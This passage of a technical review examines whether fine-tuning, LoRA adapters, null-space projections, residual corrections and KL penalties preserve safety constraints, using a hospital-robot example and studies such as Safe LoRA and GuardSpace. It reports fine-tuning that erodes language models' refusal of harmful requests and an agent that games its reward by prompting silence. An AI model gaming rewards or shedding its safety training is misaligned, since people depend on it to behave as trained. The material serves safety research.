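Their explanation rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They compute

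$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy before fine-tuning and $\pi$ the policy after it. In a small image-classification test, this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models for 71%. On-policy learning tends to keep it low because it reweights actions that the policy already takes. For an idealised one-step problem with a pass-or-fail reward, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the policy gradient ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one. They also trained the image classifier by imitation on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the old behaviour, which imitation can also do with the right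 data.

The experiment tests a task skill in states that the agent never visits, because the can training contained no drawer tasks. The explanation doesn't cover such states, because it relies on a change measured only on inputs from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large change on those inputs damages other abilities.

In the earlier model with one shared weight, learning to take ramps fast 99% of the time instead of 50% produces a divergence of 1.61 on the ramps. Reinforcement learning and imitation both do this by raising the same two weights equally, so they weaken the constraint near people by the same amount. On-policy learning can choose the closest solution only when the task allows more than one. If the two situations shared no weight, the divergence on the ramps would still be 1.61, but the constraint would be unaffected. Divergence on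 the ramps therefore doesn't show whether the constraint has weakened.

This may also explain why the finding is consistent with the forgetting in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where Wołczyk and colleagues also used an on-policy method. Their agent had to learn several rooms it had never seen, which requires a large change in behaviour. OpenVLA, by contrast, must have picked up the can at least occasionally from the start, since it would otherwise have learned nothing from a reward given only for success. The four-stage robot arm and the agents on the hill learned from stored experience, a type of reinforcement learning that Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study.

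*Towards Long-Lived Robots* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds support, reporting a 22% gain in average success over supervised fine-tuning when a robot model learns tasks one after another. Their method also penalises distance from a reference policy and rewards similarity to expert demonstrations, so the gain can't be credited to on-policy learning alone.

On-policy learning can leave a rare constraint unpractised, which these comparisons don't test. A robot that learns from its own night deliveries sees no people, so it never practises slowing down near them. Demonstrations can include slow passes near people even if the new task has none, and imitating them would give the robot that practice.

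### How far the evidence supports "first"

The best evidence that practice makes the difference comes from reordering the robot arm's stages. When Wołczyk and colleagues put the two familiar stages first, the agent practised them from the start and forgot nothing, whereas its performance on them collapsed when they came last.

They also varied the number of new stages before the familiar ones and measured how much faster the pretrained agent learned the familiar stages than an agent trained from scratch. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means perfect performance throughout:

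| New stages before the familiar ones | Peg removal | Push-wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The benefit of pretraining shrinks as the delay grows, but the estimates are imprecise. For push-wall with one new stage, the 90% confidence interval is −0.19 to 0.43. The table also shows the effect of a longer absence, which isn't quite the same as the effect of rare visits.

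None of these experiments trains one agent with both a rare and a common constraint and records which fails first. The claim that rare constraints fail first is an inference from the balance between drift and correction, and it assumes that rare and common constraints drift equally fast and that the reward supports both. A rare constraint may also start with a smaller margin if it came up less often in the original training, in which case the same drift would cause more violations.

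When the reward opposes the constraint, frequently used safety behaviours are forgotten first, because the reward pushes against a constraint only in the states that trigger it. With a gain of 0.07 for rushing and a step size of 1, a skill that starts at 2% violations takes about 8,100 updates to reach 50% if trigger states make up a tenth of the data, and about 810,000 if they make up a thousandth. A robot trained for fast daytime deliveries would then probably stop slowing down for people, whom it meets constantly, long before it forgot how to brake at the stairs.

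## Do small adapters protect the constraints of a frozen skill?

When engineers add an adapter to "drive", the robot's behaviour depends on the original weights and the adapter together. So the robot may not slow down near people, even though the weights trained to make it do so are unchanged.

### Low-rank adaptation

The most common adapter is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, so that the layer uses

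$$W' = W + BA$$

The *rank* $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

Suppose that "drive" contains the rule "brake if $w \cdot x$ is positive", where $x$ describes the scene in two numbers. The first is 1 if a person is within 2 metres and 0 otherwise. The second is the steepness of the floor. With $w = (2, 0)$, the rule ignores the floor and brakes for people. On a ramp of steepness 0.5 with a person nearby, $x = (1, 0.5)$ and

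$$w \cdot x = 2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.5 = 2$$

so the robot brakes. Now suppose that training on the delivery reward produces an adapter equal to $(-3, 0)$. The combined weights are $(-1, 0)$, the result is −1, and the robot no longer brakes. The frozen weights still contribute 2, as they always did, but the adapter contributes −3.

The low rank doesn't prevent this. The rule is a single row of numbers, so any change to it has a rank of at most one. In a larger matrix, a rank-one update can still add any vector $v$ to the layer's response to one chosen input $x^*$, by setting $BA = v\,x^{*\top}/|x^*|^2$.

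The size of the update matters more. An update $u$ changes $w \cdot x$ by at most $|u|\,|x|$. In the example, $|x|$ is about 1.12, so no update shorter than 1.79 could have stopped the robot from braking. The adapter above has length 3. LoRA does not limit the length of the update. In a deep network, the bounds for the separate layers multiply and soon become too loose to be useful.

One advantage of adapters is that an engineer can remove them. Without $BA$, the layer uses $W$ again, and "drive" is exactly the old skill with the old constraint. This works only if the adapter is still separate from the original weights. Engineers often merge the two after training because a merged layer needs no extra computation, and they then need a saved copy of $W$ or of the adapter to recover the old skill.

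### Robot models that forgot little

The best results for adapters come from Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter variant of OpenVLA, on sequences of five simulated robot tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The model learned the tasks one after another, without access to earlier ones. It had up to 10,240 attempts per task and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They used on-policy reinforcement learning, which tends to stay close to the old behaviour, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter with about 100 million parameters.

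They define forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate from when the robot finished learning it to the end of the sequence. Over three sets of tasks, forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, where a negative number means old tasks improved. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when they changed the camera position, the lighting, the order of the tasks or the robot model. Success on tasks left out of training rose slightly in most of these tests.

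On one of the sets, they removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Forgetting (points) | Final success on trained tasks | Final success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 0.3 | 81.2% | 57.1% |
| Imitation of demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% | 1.1% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Small network with 12 million parameters | 11.4 | 13.1% | 0.0% |

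LoRA clearly helped here, but it didn't protect old skills by itself, since the robot that learned by imitation forgot nearly everything even with LoRA. The robot trained without LoRA fell from 56.9% to 7.3% on the trained tasks, so it failed to learn the new tasks as well as forgetting the old ones. Hu and colleagues kept all the other training settings the same, but full training may need a smaller learning rate than LoRA does, so better settings might have narrowed the gap between training with and without LoRA.

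Their measurements also suggest that low rank is not what protects the old skills. With a rank of 512, the adapter changed each layer in about as many directions as full training did, but forgetting was still only 0.6 points. Full training changed the weights about ten times as much as the adapter did, measured by the nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of all the directions in an update. It also spread its high-rank changes less evenly, concentrating them in some layers. Hu and colleagues suspect that these uneven changes overwrite earlier knowledge, though they didn't test this separately.

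All of these numbers are task success rates, so they don't show whether a constraint would survive. In all five tasks in the table, the robot picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position differs, so learning one task probably rehearses the others. Similar states don't rehearse a constraint in this way. This similarity can't explain the whole result, because forgetting was also near zero on a more varied sequence, in which a robot turned a tap, closed a drawer and pressed a button on a coffee machine. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) also trains LoRA adapters on a frozen robot model by reinforcement learning, and it too reports only success rates.

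Hu and colleagues also tried a separate adapter for each task, active only during that task. Forgetting was exactly zero because training on later tasks never changes earlier adapters. Final success was 1 to 2 points lower than with a single shared adapter. For the hospital robot, separate adapters would preserve its behaviour on old deliveries but would not protect the people it meets on new ones, because the new adapter is active then. The engineer could instead switch the adapter off whenever a person is within 2 metres. "Drive" would then slow down as before, if something outside the adapter detects the person.

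### Safety lost through small adapters

Studies of language models have directly measured a constraint that developers train into the models, the refusal of harmful requests. Here the harmful request is the trigger state and the refusal is the constrained behaviour. None of the models in the following studies has a planner or separate skills, and all learned by imitating examples.

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, with rank-8 adapters on only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. The model failed to refuse 3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 96% after training on 100 harmful examples. Training all the weights on the same examples gave 95%, so the small adapter offered no protection. This resembles the case in which "drive" learns from demonstrations of an operator rushing past people.

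The constraint also weakened when the training data contained nothing harmful, which looks like passive drift. After training on about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers, the same model failed to refuse 87% of harmful requests. This measure counts any answer without typical words of refusal as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is harmless. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers at 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.66 after training on the harmful examples, so many of the answers were probably mild. The effect also depends on the data and the model. The rate of failed refusals rose only to 10% after training on 1,000 dialogue summaries. For a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose by only about 3 points after training on the ordinary instructions.

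An older comparison even found LoRA to be less safe than full training. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, studied LLaVA-v1.5, which developers had made by fine-tuning a language model to work with images. They asked each version 200 unsafe questions in text and counted how many it didn't refuse:

| Version | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
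|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| All weights trained | 26.5% | 10.0% |
| LoRA | 31.0% | 14.5% |
| All weights trained, unsafe examples removed | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| LoRA, unsafe examples removed | 21.5% | 10.5% |

An automatic filter found 247 unsafe examples in the training data. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data and so picked up more from these examples. After they removed them, the gap disappeared for the smaller model. For the larger one it stayed at 4 points on this test, or 8 questions out of 200, but LoRA came out slightly safer on a separate set of harmful instructions. These results show that training fewer weights didn't make these models safer, but they are too close to show that LoRA is worse in general.

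More recently, Gulati and Raval (2026) varied the size of the adapter in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They trained Gemma3-4B, a model for images and text, on 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model rated its answers from 0 to 100 for *misalignment*, here meaning harmful or biased content. For each question they kept the worst of three answers. On questions about images, the original model scored 1.4. After training, it scored 39.1 with an adapter of rank 8, 70.7 with rank 128 and 71.4 with rank 256.

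A lower rank therefore reduced the damage without preventing it, perhaps only because a smaller adapter learned less of everything in the same amount of training. The measured damage also depended heavily on the test. With a rank of 8, the model scored only 1.2 on questions without images, about the same as the original model on questions with them. An engineer who tested only text would have concluded that the small adapter was safe. Similarly, an engineer who tested "drive" only with adults in good light might miss a loss that appears with children or in the dark.

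Adapter rank mattered in Gulati and Raval's experiments but hardly mattered in the robot experiments of Hu and colleagues. The two sets of experiments used very different training signals. The robots were trained on whether each attempt succeeded or failed, which carries very little information, and nothing in the reward discouraged the old tasks. Gulati and Raval used examples that contradicted the model's earlier training word by word, and a larger adapter could absorb more of them. A reward for fast deliveries falls somewhere between the two. It carries little information per delivery but discourages slowing down near people, and an adapter needs very little capacity to learn not to brake for them. None of these studies tested such a case.

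### Adapters that avoid safety-relevant directions

Some adapters aim to leave safety alone while they learn the task. Hsu and colleagues designed Safe LoRA, which corrects an adapter after training. It needs two versions of the original model, one from before safety training and one from after. For each layer, the difference between them is

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

They take the space spanned by $V$ to represent safety and project the adapter onto it:

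$$BA \;\rightarrow\; C\,BA, \qquad C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

In practice, the method uses a faster approximation, $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where the denominator measures the overall size of $V$. It compares the adapter before and after projection, layer by layer, and uses the projected version only in layers where the two point in clearly different directions. This limits the loss of performance on the new task.

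In tests on a model trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, the method reduced the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 45% to 9%. The score for the summaries fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. For the model trained on ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse fell from 87% to 7%.

The explanation is less convincing than the results. An update equal to $-V$ would turn the safe layer back into the unsafe one, but it lies in the same space as $V$, so the exact projection leaves it unchanged. The method may work partly by shrinking the adapter. When Hsu and colleagues projected every layer of the model trained on 100 harmful examples, its scores for safety and general ability returned almost exactly to those of the original model, as they would have if most of the adapter had been removed.

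To use this method on "drive", an engineer would need the skill's weights from before it learned to slow down near people. If it learned to slow down from the start, no such version exists, but the engineer could make one by training the skill not to slow down. Hsu and colleagues tried the equivalent for their language model, with nearly the same results. The difference between the two versions may also contain more than the constraint. In language models, it includes everything the model learned about holding a conversation.

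*Null-space* methods need examples of trigger states instead of a second set of weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe one called GuardSpace. They give the model several hundred harmful prompts and record the inputs $X$ that reach each layer. From these they compute a matrix $P$ that removes every direction the recorded inputs use, so that $PX = 0$. The layer then becomes

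$$W' = W_0 + BAP$$

where $W_0$ is the frozen part. On the recorded inputs, $BAPX = 0$ whatever the adapter learns, so the layer's output can't change. Then the next layer's input can't change either, and so on through the whole network.

GuardSpace also tests whether it is enough to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into components and rank them by how strongly harmful prompts use them. They freeze the most important ones and start the adapter from the least important. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems, with unsafe examples making up a tenth of the data, and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to new malicious prompts:

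| Version | Unsafe answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safety-relevant components frozen, no projection | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Freezing the safety-relevant components made almost no difference, probably because the adapter outweighed them, as it did in the braking example, where the frozen weights still contributed 2. The projection provided nearly all the protection, because it limits how the adapter can change the output on harmful prompts.

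The projection protects only what the recorded examples cover. In the braking example, suppose engineers record one trigger state, a person on a ramp, $x = (1, 0.5)$. Only updates that are multiples of $(1, -2)$ leave the result for this state unchanged. Now suppose a new task requires the robot to brake on steep ramps even when nobody is there. Without a projection, training might add $(0, 7.5)$ to the weights, and the robot would still brake for people everywhere. The projection turns this update into $(-3, 6)$, and the weights become $(-1, 6)$. The result for the person on the ramp is still 2, but for a person on a flat floor, where $x = (1, 0)$, it falls from 2 to −1, so the robot drives on.

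Recording the person on the flat floor as well would prevent this. But the two recorded states would then use both available directions, so the adapter could learn nothing. A real layer has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room to learn, but the trade-off is the same. With 120 recorded prompts, the model of Zhang and colleagues still gave unsafe answers 25% of the time. With more than 220, the rate fell to between 4% and 6% and then levelled off, while accuracy hardly changed. The test prompts were new, so the protection extended beyond the recorded ones. For "drive", the engineers would need recordings of people of all heights, everywhere the robot might meet them.

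### A correction added to the action

Another kind of adapter leaves the inside of the skill alone and changes its output. Rana, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Skill Policies*, add a learned correction to each action of a frozen skill. (They call their system ReSkill, but it isn't the 2026 system of that name.) Every ten steps, a planner sends the frozen skill network a command $z$. At each step the network proposes an action $a'$, and a second, smaller policy looks at the state, the command and the proposal before choosing a correction $\delta a$. The robot then carries out

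$$a = a' + \delta a$$

The planner and the correction learn together from the new task's reward. The skills came from simple hand-written programs that pushed and grasped a block on an empty table. The new tasks for the simulated arm included pushing a block on a slippery surface and stacking it higher than those programs could lift. With the corrections, the agent reached higher rewards than with the frozen skills alone. Rana and colleagues had to introduce the corrections gradually over the first 20,000 steps, because random early corrections would have disrupted the useful skills.

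Rana and colleagues describe the corrections as giving the agent "full control", which means the corrections can also override a constraint. If the frozen "drive" skill proposes 0.3 metres per second near a person, a correction of +0.7 makes the robot pass at full speed. The delivery reward favours this correction as much as it would favour changing the skill itself. Rana and colleagues measured success on the new tasks but did not measure whether any constraint held.

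A limit on the size of the correction changes the situation. Suppose that the frozen skill never exceeds 0.5 metres per second near people, and fixed code keeps the correction between −0.1 and 0.1. Then

$$a \le 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$$

This worst case holds regardless of the reward, the length of training or what the correction learns. No comparable number is available for an ordinary LoRA adapter, because a small change inside a deep network can change its output a lot. The reward will probably push the correction to its limit, because going from 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second on the 3-metre stretch of corridor saves one second, which is worth 0.01 per person. An engineer who needs a true limit of 0.5 metres per second should therefore start with a skill that stays below 0.4. This leaves the skill less freedom to adapt, but small corrections can still be useful, as they were in the navigation tests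 of Nagahisa and colleagues.

The calculation holds only if the frozen skill keeps its own limit. A "drive" skill that passes one person in ten at 1.0 metre per second could now pass them at 1.1, if the motors allow it. The bound also applies to each action separately, so small corrections can add up. A sideways correction of 0.1 metres per second moves the robot half a metre in five seconds. If "drive" normally passes people half a metre away and doesn't steer back, the robot will hit someone without exceeding 0.6 metres per second.

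## How well do penalties on behaviour hold a skill to its earlier conduct?

An engineer can also train all of the skill's weights and add an *anchor*, a penalty that grows as the skill departs from its earlier behaviour. Some anchors penalise changes in the weights instead. Unlike a cap on the size of a correction, an anchor sets no firm limit, so a large enough gain in task reward can outweigh the penalty.

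### KL divergence and two kinds of anchor

Most anchors measure change by the KL divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution is $P$. Suppose the old "drive" skill rushed past people 0.1% of the time and the new one does so half the time. The divergence is 2.76 with the new skill as $P$, but 0.69 with the old skill as $P$.

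Wołczyk and colleagues compare two anchors that use this divergence on different sets of states. Write $\pi_0$ for a frozen copy of the old policy and $\pi$ for the policy in training. *Kickstarting* adds the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

on the states that the current policy visits. *Behaviour cloning* adds

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

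where $\mathcal{B}$ is a store of states from the old policy's training.

If the robot now makes only night deliveries through empty corridors, kickstarting never compares the two skills near a person. It can protect the robot's slowing near people only indirectly, by limiting changes to its behaviour in other situations. In the earlier model with one shared weight, learning to take ramps fast 99% of the time raised the rate of rushing past people from 2% to 17%. If kickstarting halves the change in the ramp's logit, the robot takes ramps fast only 91% of the time and still rushes past 6% of people, three times the original rate.

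With behaviour cloning on stored encounters with people, by contrast, training can lower the weight that only those encounters use far enough to cancel the rise in the shared weight. The robot can then take ramps fast 99% of the time and slow down for people almost as reliably as before.

The store has to contain the trigger states, though. A store of corridor scenes won't preserve hard braking at the top of a staircase. When a skill takes commands from a planner, each entry also needs a command, because the skill's action depends on it. If every stored command is a target speed of 1.0 metre per second or less, the penalty doesn't cover what the skill does when a new planner sends 3.0.

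Engineers can fill some of these gaps without old recordings by simulating the missing scenes, because the frozen copy gives action probabilities for any state. But if the old "drive" made mistakes, such as keeping its full speed until it was 1.3 metres from a small child, an anchor to the copy preserves those too.

### How much reward outweighs the penalty

In a trigger state that the robot does visit, the reward may push against the anchor. Consider a single decision, with the new policy first in the divergence. Training then maximises

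$$\sum_a \pi(a)A(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $A(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ must have the same value for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}$$

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, obtain the same form and call it an exponential tilting of the old distribution.

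Suppose a forbidden action starts with a probability of 0.001 and has an advantage of 1 over the only alternative. With $\beta = 0.5$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and its probability ends at about 0.7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the probability ends at about 96%. The penalty excludes an action completely only if its starting probability is exactly zero, and a network with a softmax output never assigns a probability of zero.

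The penalty also holds back changes that the engineer wants. Suppose "drive" starts by rushing past 0.1% of people, which gains 0.07, and by taking half of all ramps fast, which gains 0.05:

| Strength $\beta$ | Takes ramps fast | Rushes past people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | 84% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 52% |

Wołczyk and colleagues put the old policy first, which changes the result. An action that the old policy never took then adds nothing to the sum, so taking it is penalised only because the other actions become less frequent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the forbidden action from the first example ends at a probability of about 50% instead of 0.7%, and even an action that starts at zero probability can become more likely.

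Behaviour cloning lets the engineer compensate for this by choosing what goes into the store. If training can adjust each state separately, the penalty's effective strength in a state is $\beta$ times that state's share of the store, divided by its share of the robot's visits. With $\beta = 0.01$ and the old policy first, the rate of rushing settles at 86% if encounters with people are equally common in the store and in the new task. If they make up half of the store but 5% of the robot's visits, the effective strength is 0.1 and the rate settles at 0.3%.

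### Which anchor worked where

Wołczyk and colleagues tested both anchors, and two other ways of retaining old behaviour, on the three problems where plain fine-tuning had forgotten so much:

| Method | NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge | Four-stage robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | best, over 10,000 points | failed | failed |
| Behaviour cloning | second, over 5,000 points | best | best, 80% success |
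| Old experience kept in the replay buffer | not tested | not tested | second |
| Penalty on weight changes | poor | learned faster than plain fine-tuning but levelled off lower | third |

Kickstarting doubled the starting policy's score in NetHack, where that policy was a useful guide because it behaved reasonably in most states it visited. The other two problems had a state coverage gap, meaning that the old policy had not been trained on the opening stages, and kickstarting held the agent to its untrained behaviour there. Behaviour cloning left the agent free to learn the opening stages while rehearsing the later ones. The 80% figure is the share of attempts in which the arm completed all four stages.

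Even in NetHack, kickstarting had trouble with the puzzle level that unlocks useful equipment. The agent didn't reach that level at the start of fine-tuning, so the penalty wasn't applied there. Behaviour cloning used states from the expert's games, so it kept training the agent on the solution. Of these tests, this is the closest parallel to a constraint that applies only in rarely visited states, although solving the puzzle is a task skill, not a constraint.

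Keeping old experience in the replay buffer works only with algorithms that learn from stored experience, so it cannot be used with the algorithms chosen for the two games. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that any of these methods can do harm if the old policy was poor, and that it may be hard to identify the states where that policy should be preserved.

Poyarkov and colleagues compared similar anchors on their robot model with LoRA adapters. After a million training steps, the success rate in unfamiliar settings was 0.77 with a KL penalty on visited states, 0.74 with imitation of stored demonstrations and 0.64 with neither. Each version had only one or two training runs, so the gap between the two anchors is weak evidence that either is better. The reference policy had already learned the task from demonstrations, so kickstarting didn't have the coverage gap that made it fail on the robot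 arm.

They also varied the penalty's strength. A strength of 0.6 gave the rate of 0.77, while 0.1 gave only 0.52, below the version without a penalty. In most runs they faded the penalty out between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and keeping it throughout gave a slightly lower rate of 0.75. Fading makes sense for a task skill, because the reward can maintain the skill once the agent has mastered it. But fading takes $\beta$ to zero, and if obeying a constraint reduces the reward, the formula then moves the probability of the forbidden action towards 100%.

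### Skill-Critic: an anchor at each level

Skill-Critic, the joint training method of Hao and colleagues, anchors the planner and the skill to separate reference distributions, called *priors*, during later training. Both priors come from a first stage in which a network learns from demonstrations to compress each sequence of $H$ actions into a vector $z$ and to reconstruct the actions from it. The planner's reference is the skill prior $p_h(z \mid s)$, which gives the commands $z$ that the demonstrations suggest in state $s$. The skill's reference is the action prior $p_l(a \mid s,z)$, a normal distribution centred on the reconstructed action, with a spread $\sigma$ that the designer chooses.

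The planner and the skill start from these priors and then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0,H,2H,\dots} \gamma_h^t\Big(\tilde r_t - \alpha_h\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(z \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_h(z \mid s_t)\big)\Big)$$

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t - \alpha_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_l(a \mid s_t,z)\,\|\,p_l(a \mid s_t,z)\big)\Big)$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is the total reward over the $H$ steps for which a command runs, $\gamma_h$ and $\gamma$ are discount factors, and $\alpha_h$ and $\alpha_l$ set the strengths of the penalties.

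The agent updates both policies from stored experience. The planner first trained alone, for 1 million steps in the mazes and 500,000 in the robot-arm tasks, so that its value estimates were usable before the skill began to change. On the last step of each command, the skill's value estimate uses the planner's estimate for the next command, which passes distant rewards back to the skill. When Hao and colleagues removed this link in one maze, the agent eventually lost the ability to reach the goal.

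Their racing test comes closest to the hospital robot. The demonstrations came from the built-in driver of a racing game, held to low speeds, and the new reward favoured getting through a corner quickly:

| Driver | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| Frozen skills, new planner | 36.4 s |
| Frozen skills with a learned correction | 29.9 s |
| Skill-Critic | 27.2 s |
| Built-in driver at normal speed | 26.1 s |

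Skill-Critic also spent less time touching the walls than the agent with frozen skills. In a maze whose demonstrations contained only right-angled movements, it learned to move diagonally and still found the goal. On two robot-arm tasks, it earned more reward than both methods with frozen skills.

The priors preserved the ability to reach a distant goal but not slow driving. The car drove slowly throughout the demonstrations, much as "drive" consistently slows near people, but joint training on a reward for speed removed this behaviour despite the penalty. However, nobody intended low speed as a constraint. Hao and colleagues set the penalty to let the skills improve, so a stronger one might have kept the car slow.

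In the maze with diagonal passages, how much the skill changed depended on the action prior's spread, $\sigma$. With $\log\sigma = -5$ the skill could hardly change, with $-3$ it learned well, and with $-1$ it forgot what it had learned earlier. For two normal distributions with the same spread, moving the mean by $\Delta$ incurs a penalty of $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the logarithm is natural, each step from $-5$ to $-3$ to $-1$ divides the penalty for the same movement by about 55.

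Skill-Critic adjusts $\alpha_l$, rather than fixing it, so that the average divergence meets a target. In the maze, a higher target gave more reward. But an average target could weaken a constraint. If the new task requires little change, the average stays below the target, and the algorithm keeps lowering $\alpha_l$ until some behaviour, possibly the slowing near people, changes enough to reach it. As with kickstarting, the penalty also covers only the states the agent visits.

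### When the old skill is itself an imitation

A penalty anchors the new skill to the old one, but the engineer may want it to behave like the careful operators the old skill imitated. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that closeness to an imitator doesn't guarantee closeness to the people it imitates. Suppose the operators never rush past people, but the old skill, having learned from a finite number of examples, does so 0.1% of the time. A new skill that behaves the same way as the old one has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operators.

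Their main theorem shows that the problem is worse in situations that have never occurred. They study an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that describes the operators, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event, such as the first person in a green coat, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two programs because the event has never happened, so the imitator must keep some weight on the longer one. If the switch takes only 10 extra bits to describe, the longer program keeps at least $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%, of the shorter one's weight, and a new policy can follow it with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 6.9.

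In general, the size of the penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward, not on how careful the operators were. More demonstrations help very slowly, because there is always some simple event that the data don't contain.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in written conversations and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agent's total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 per conversation. With a limit of 20, it used much of this early on to switch to saying nothing, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10, it switched to silence less reliably. A second model judged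 the original a better teacher than the agent 89% of the time at a limit of 20 and 85% at a limit of 10.

For "drive" too, most of the divergence can come from switching to a new behaviour rather than continuing it, so a penalty that looks prohibitive for one action may be weak for a whole manoeuvre. Suppose the skill acts ten times a second and rushing past a person takes 30 actions. If the old skill gave each of these a probability of 0.001, the total divergence would be about 207. But if the old skill, once at full speed, held that speed 90% of the time, only the first action would have a probability of 0.001, and the total would be about 10.

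The idealised imitator is far from any real system, and Cohen and colleagues accept that current models are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The agent's silence was a simple behaviour, but the experiment didn't confirm the part of the theory in which a behaviour is simple because it maximises reward. Cohen and colleagues also defend KL divergence against one alternative, total variation distance, which measures the absolute differences between probabilities. Under a limit on that distance, only actions that maximise reward gain probability, even when the old policy is perfectly safe.

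Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the operators. Suppose three such models put the probability of rushing at 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The imitator then rushes with probability 0, slows with probability 0.99, and asks for help in the remaining 1% of cases. If one of the models matches the true operators, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the operators do. A penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as one for departing from the operators, and any action the operators would never take stays at zero probability.

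Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that requests for help become rare over time, but the method still needs people available to answer them. The method is also impossible to compute exactly, and nobody knows how to approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a simple ensemble of models where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might leave out a possibility that matters.

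### When the reward has extreme errors

Even an anchor to a perfectly safe policy can fail if the reward is sometimes wildly wrong. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is what the designer wants and $X$ is an error. They study the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution.

Take outcomes with a reward above some high threshold $t$, and raise their probability to $1/t$. This adds roughly 1 or more to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those outcomes were:

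| Old probability of a reward above $t$ | Cost for $t = 100$ | Cost for $t = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 0.94 | 0.99 |

If errors in the reward have a heavy tail, a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no penalty. That gain may be entirely error, in which case the new policy is no better for the designer than the old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of what the designer wants, a weaker penalty can lead to arbitrarily good results.

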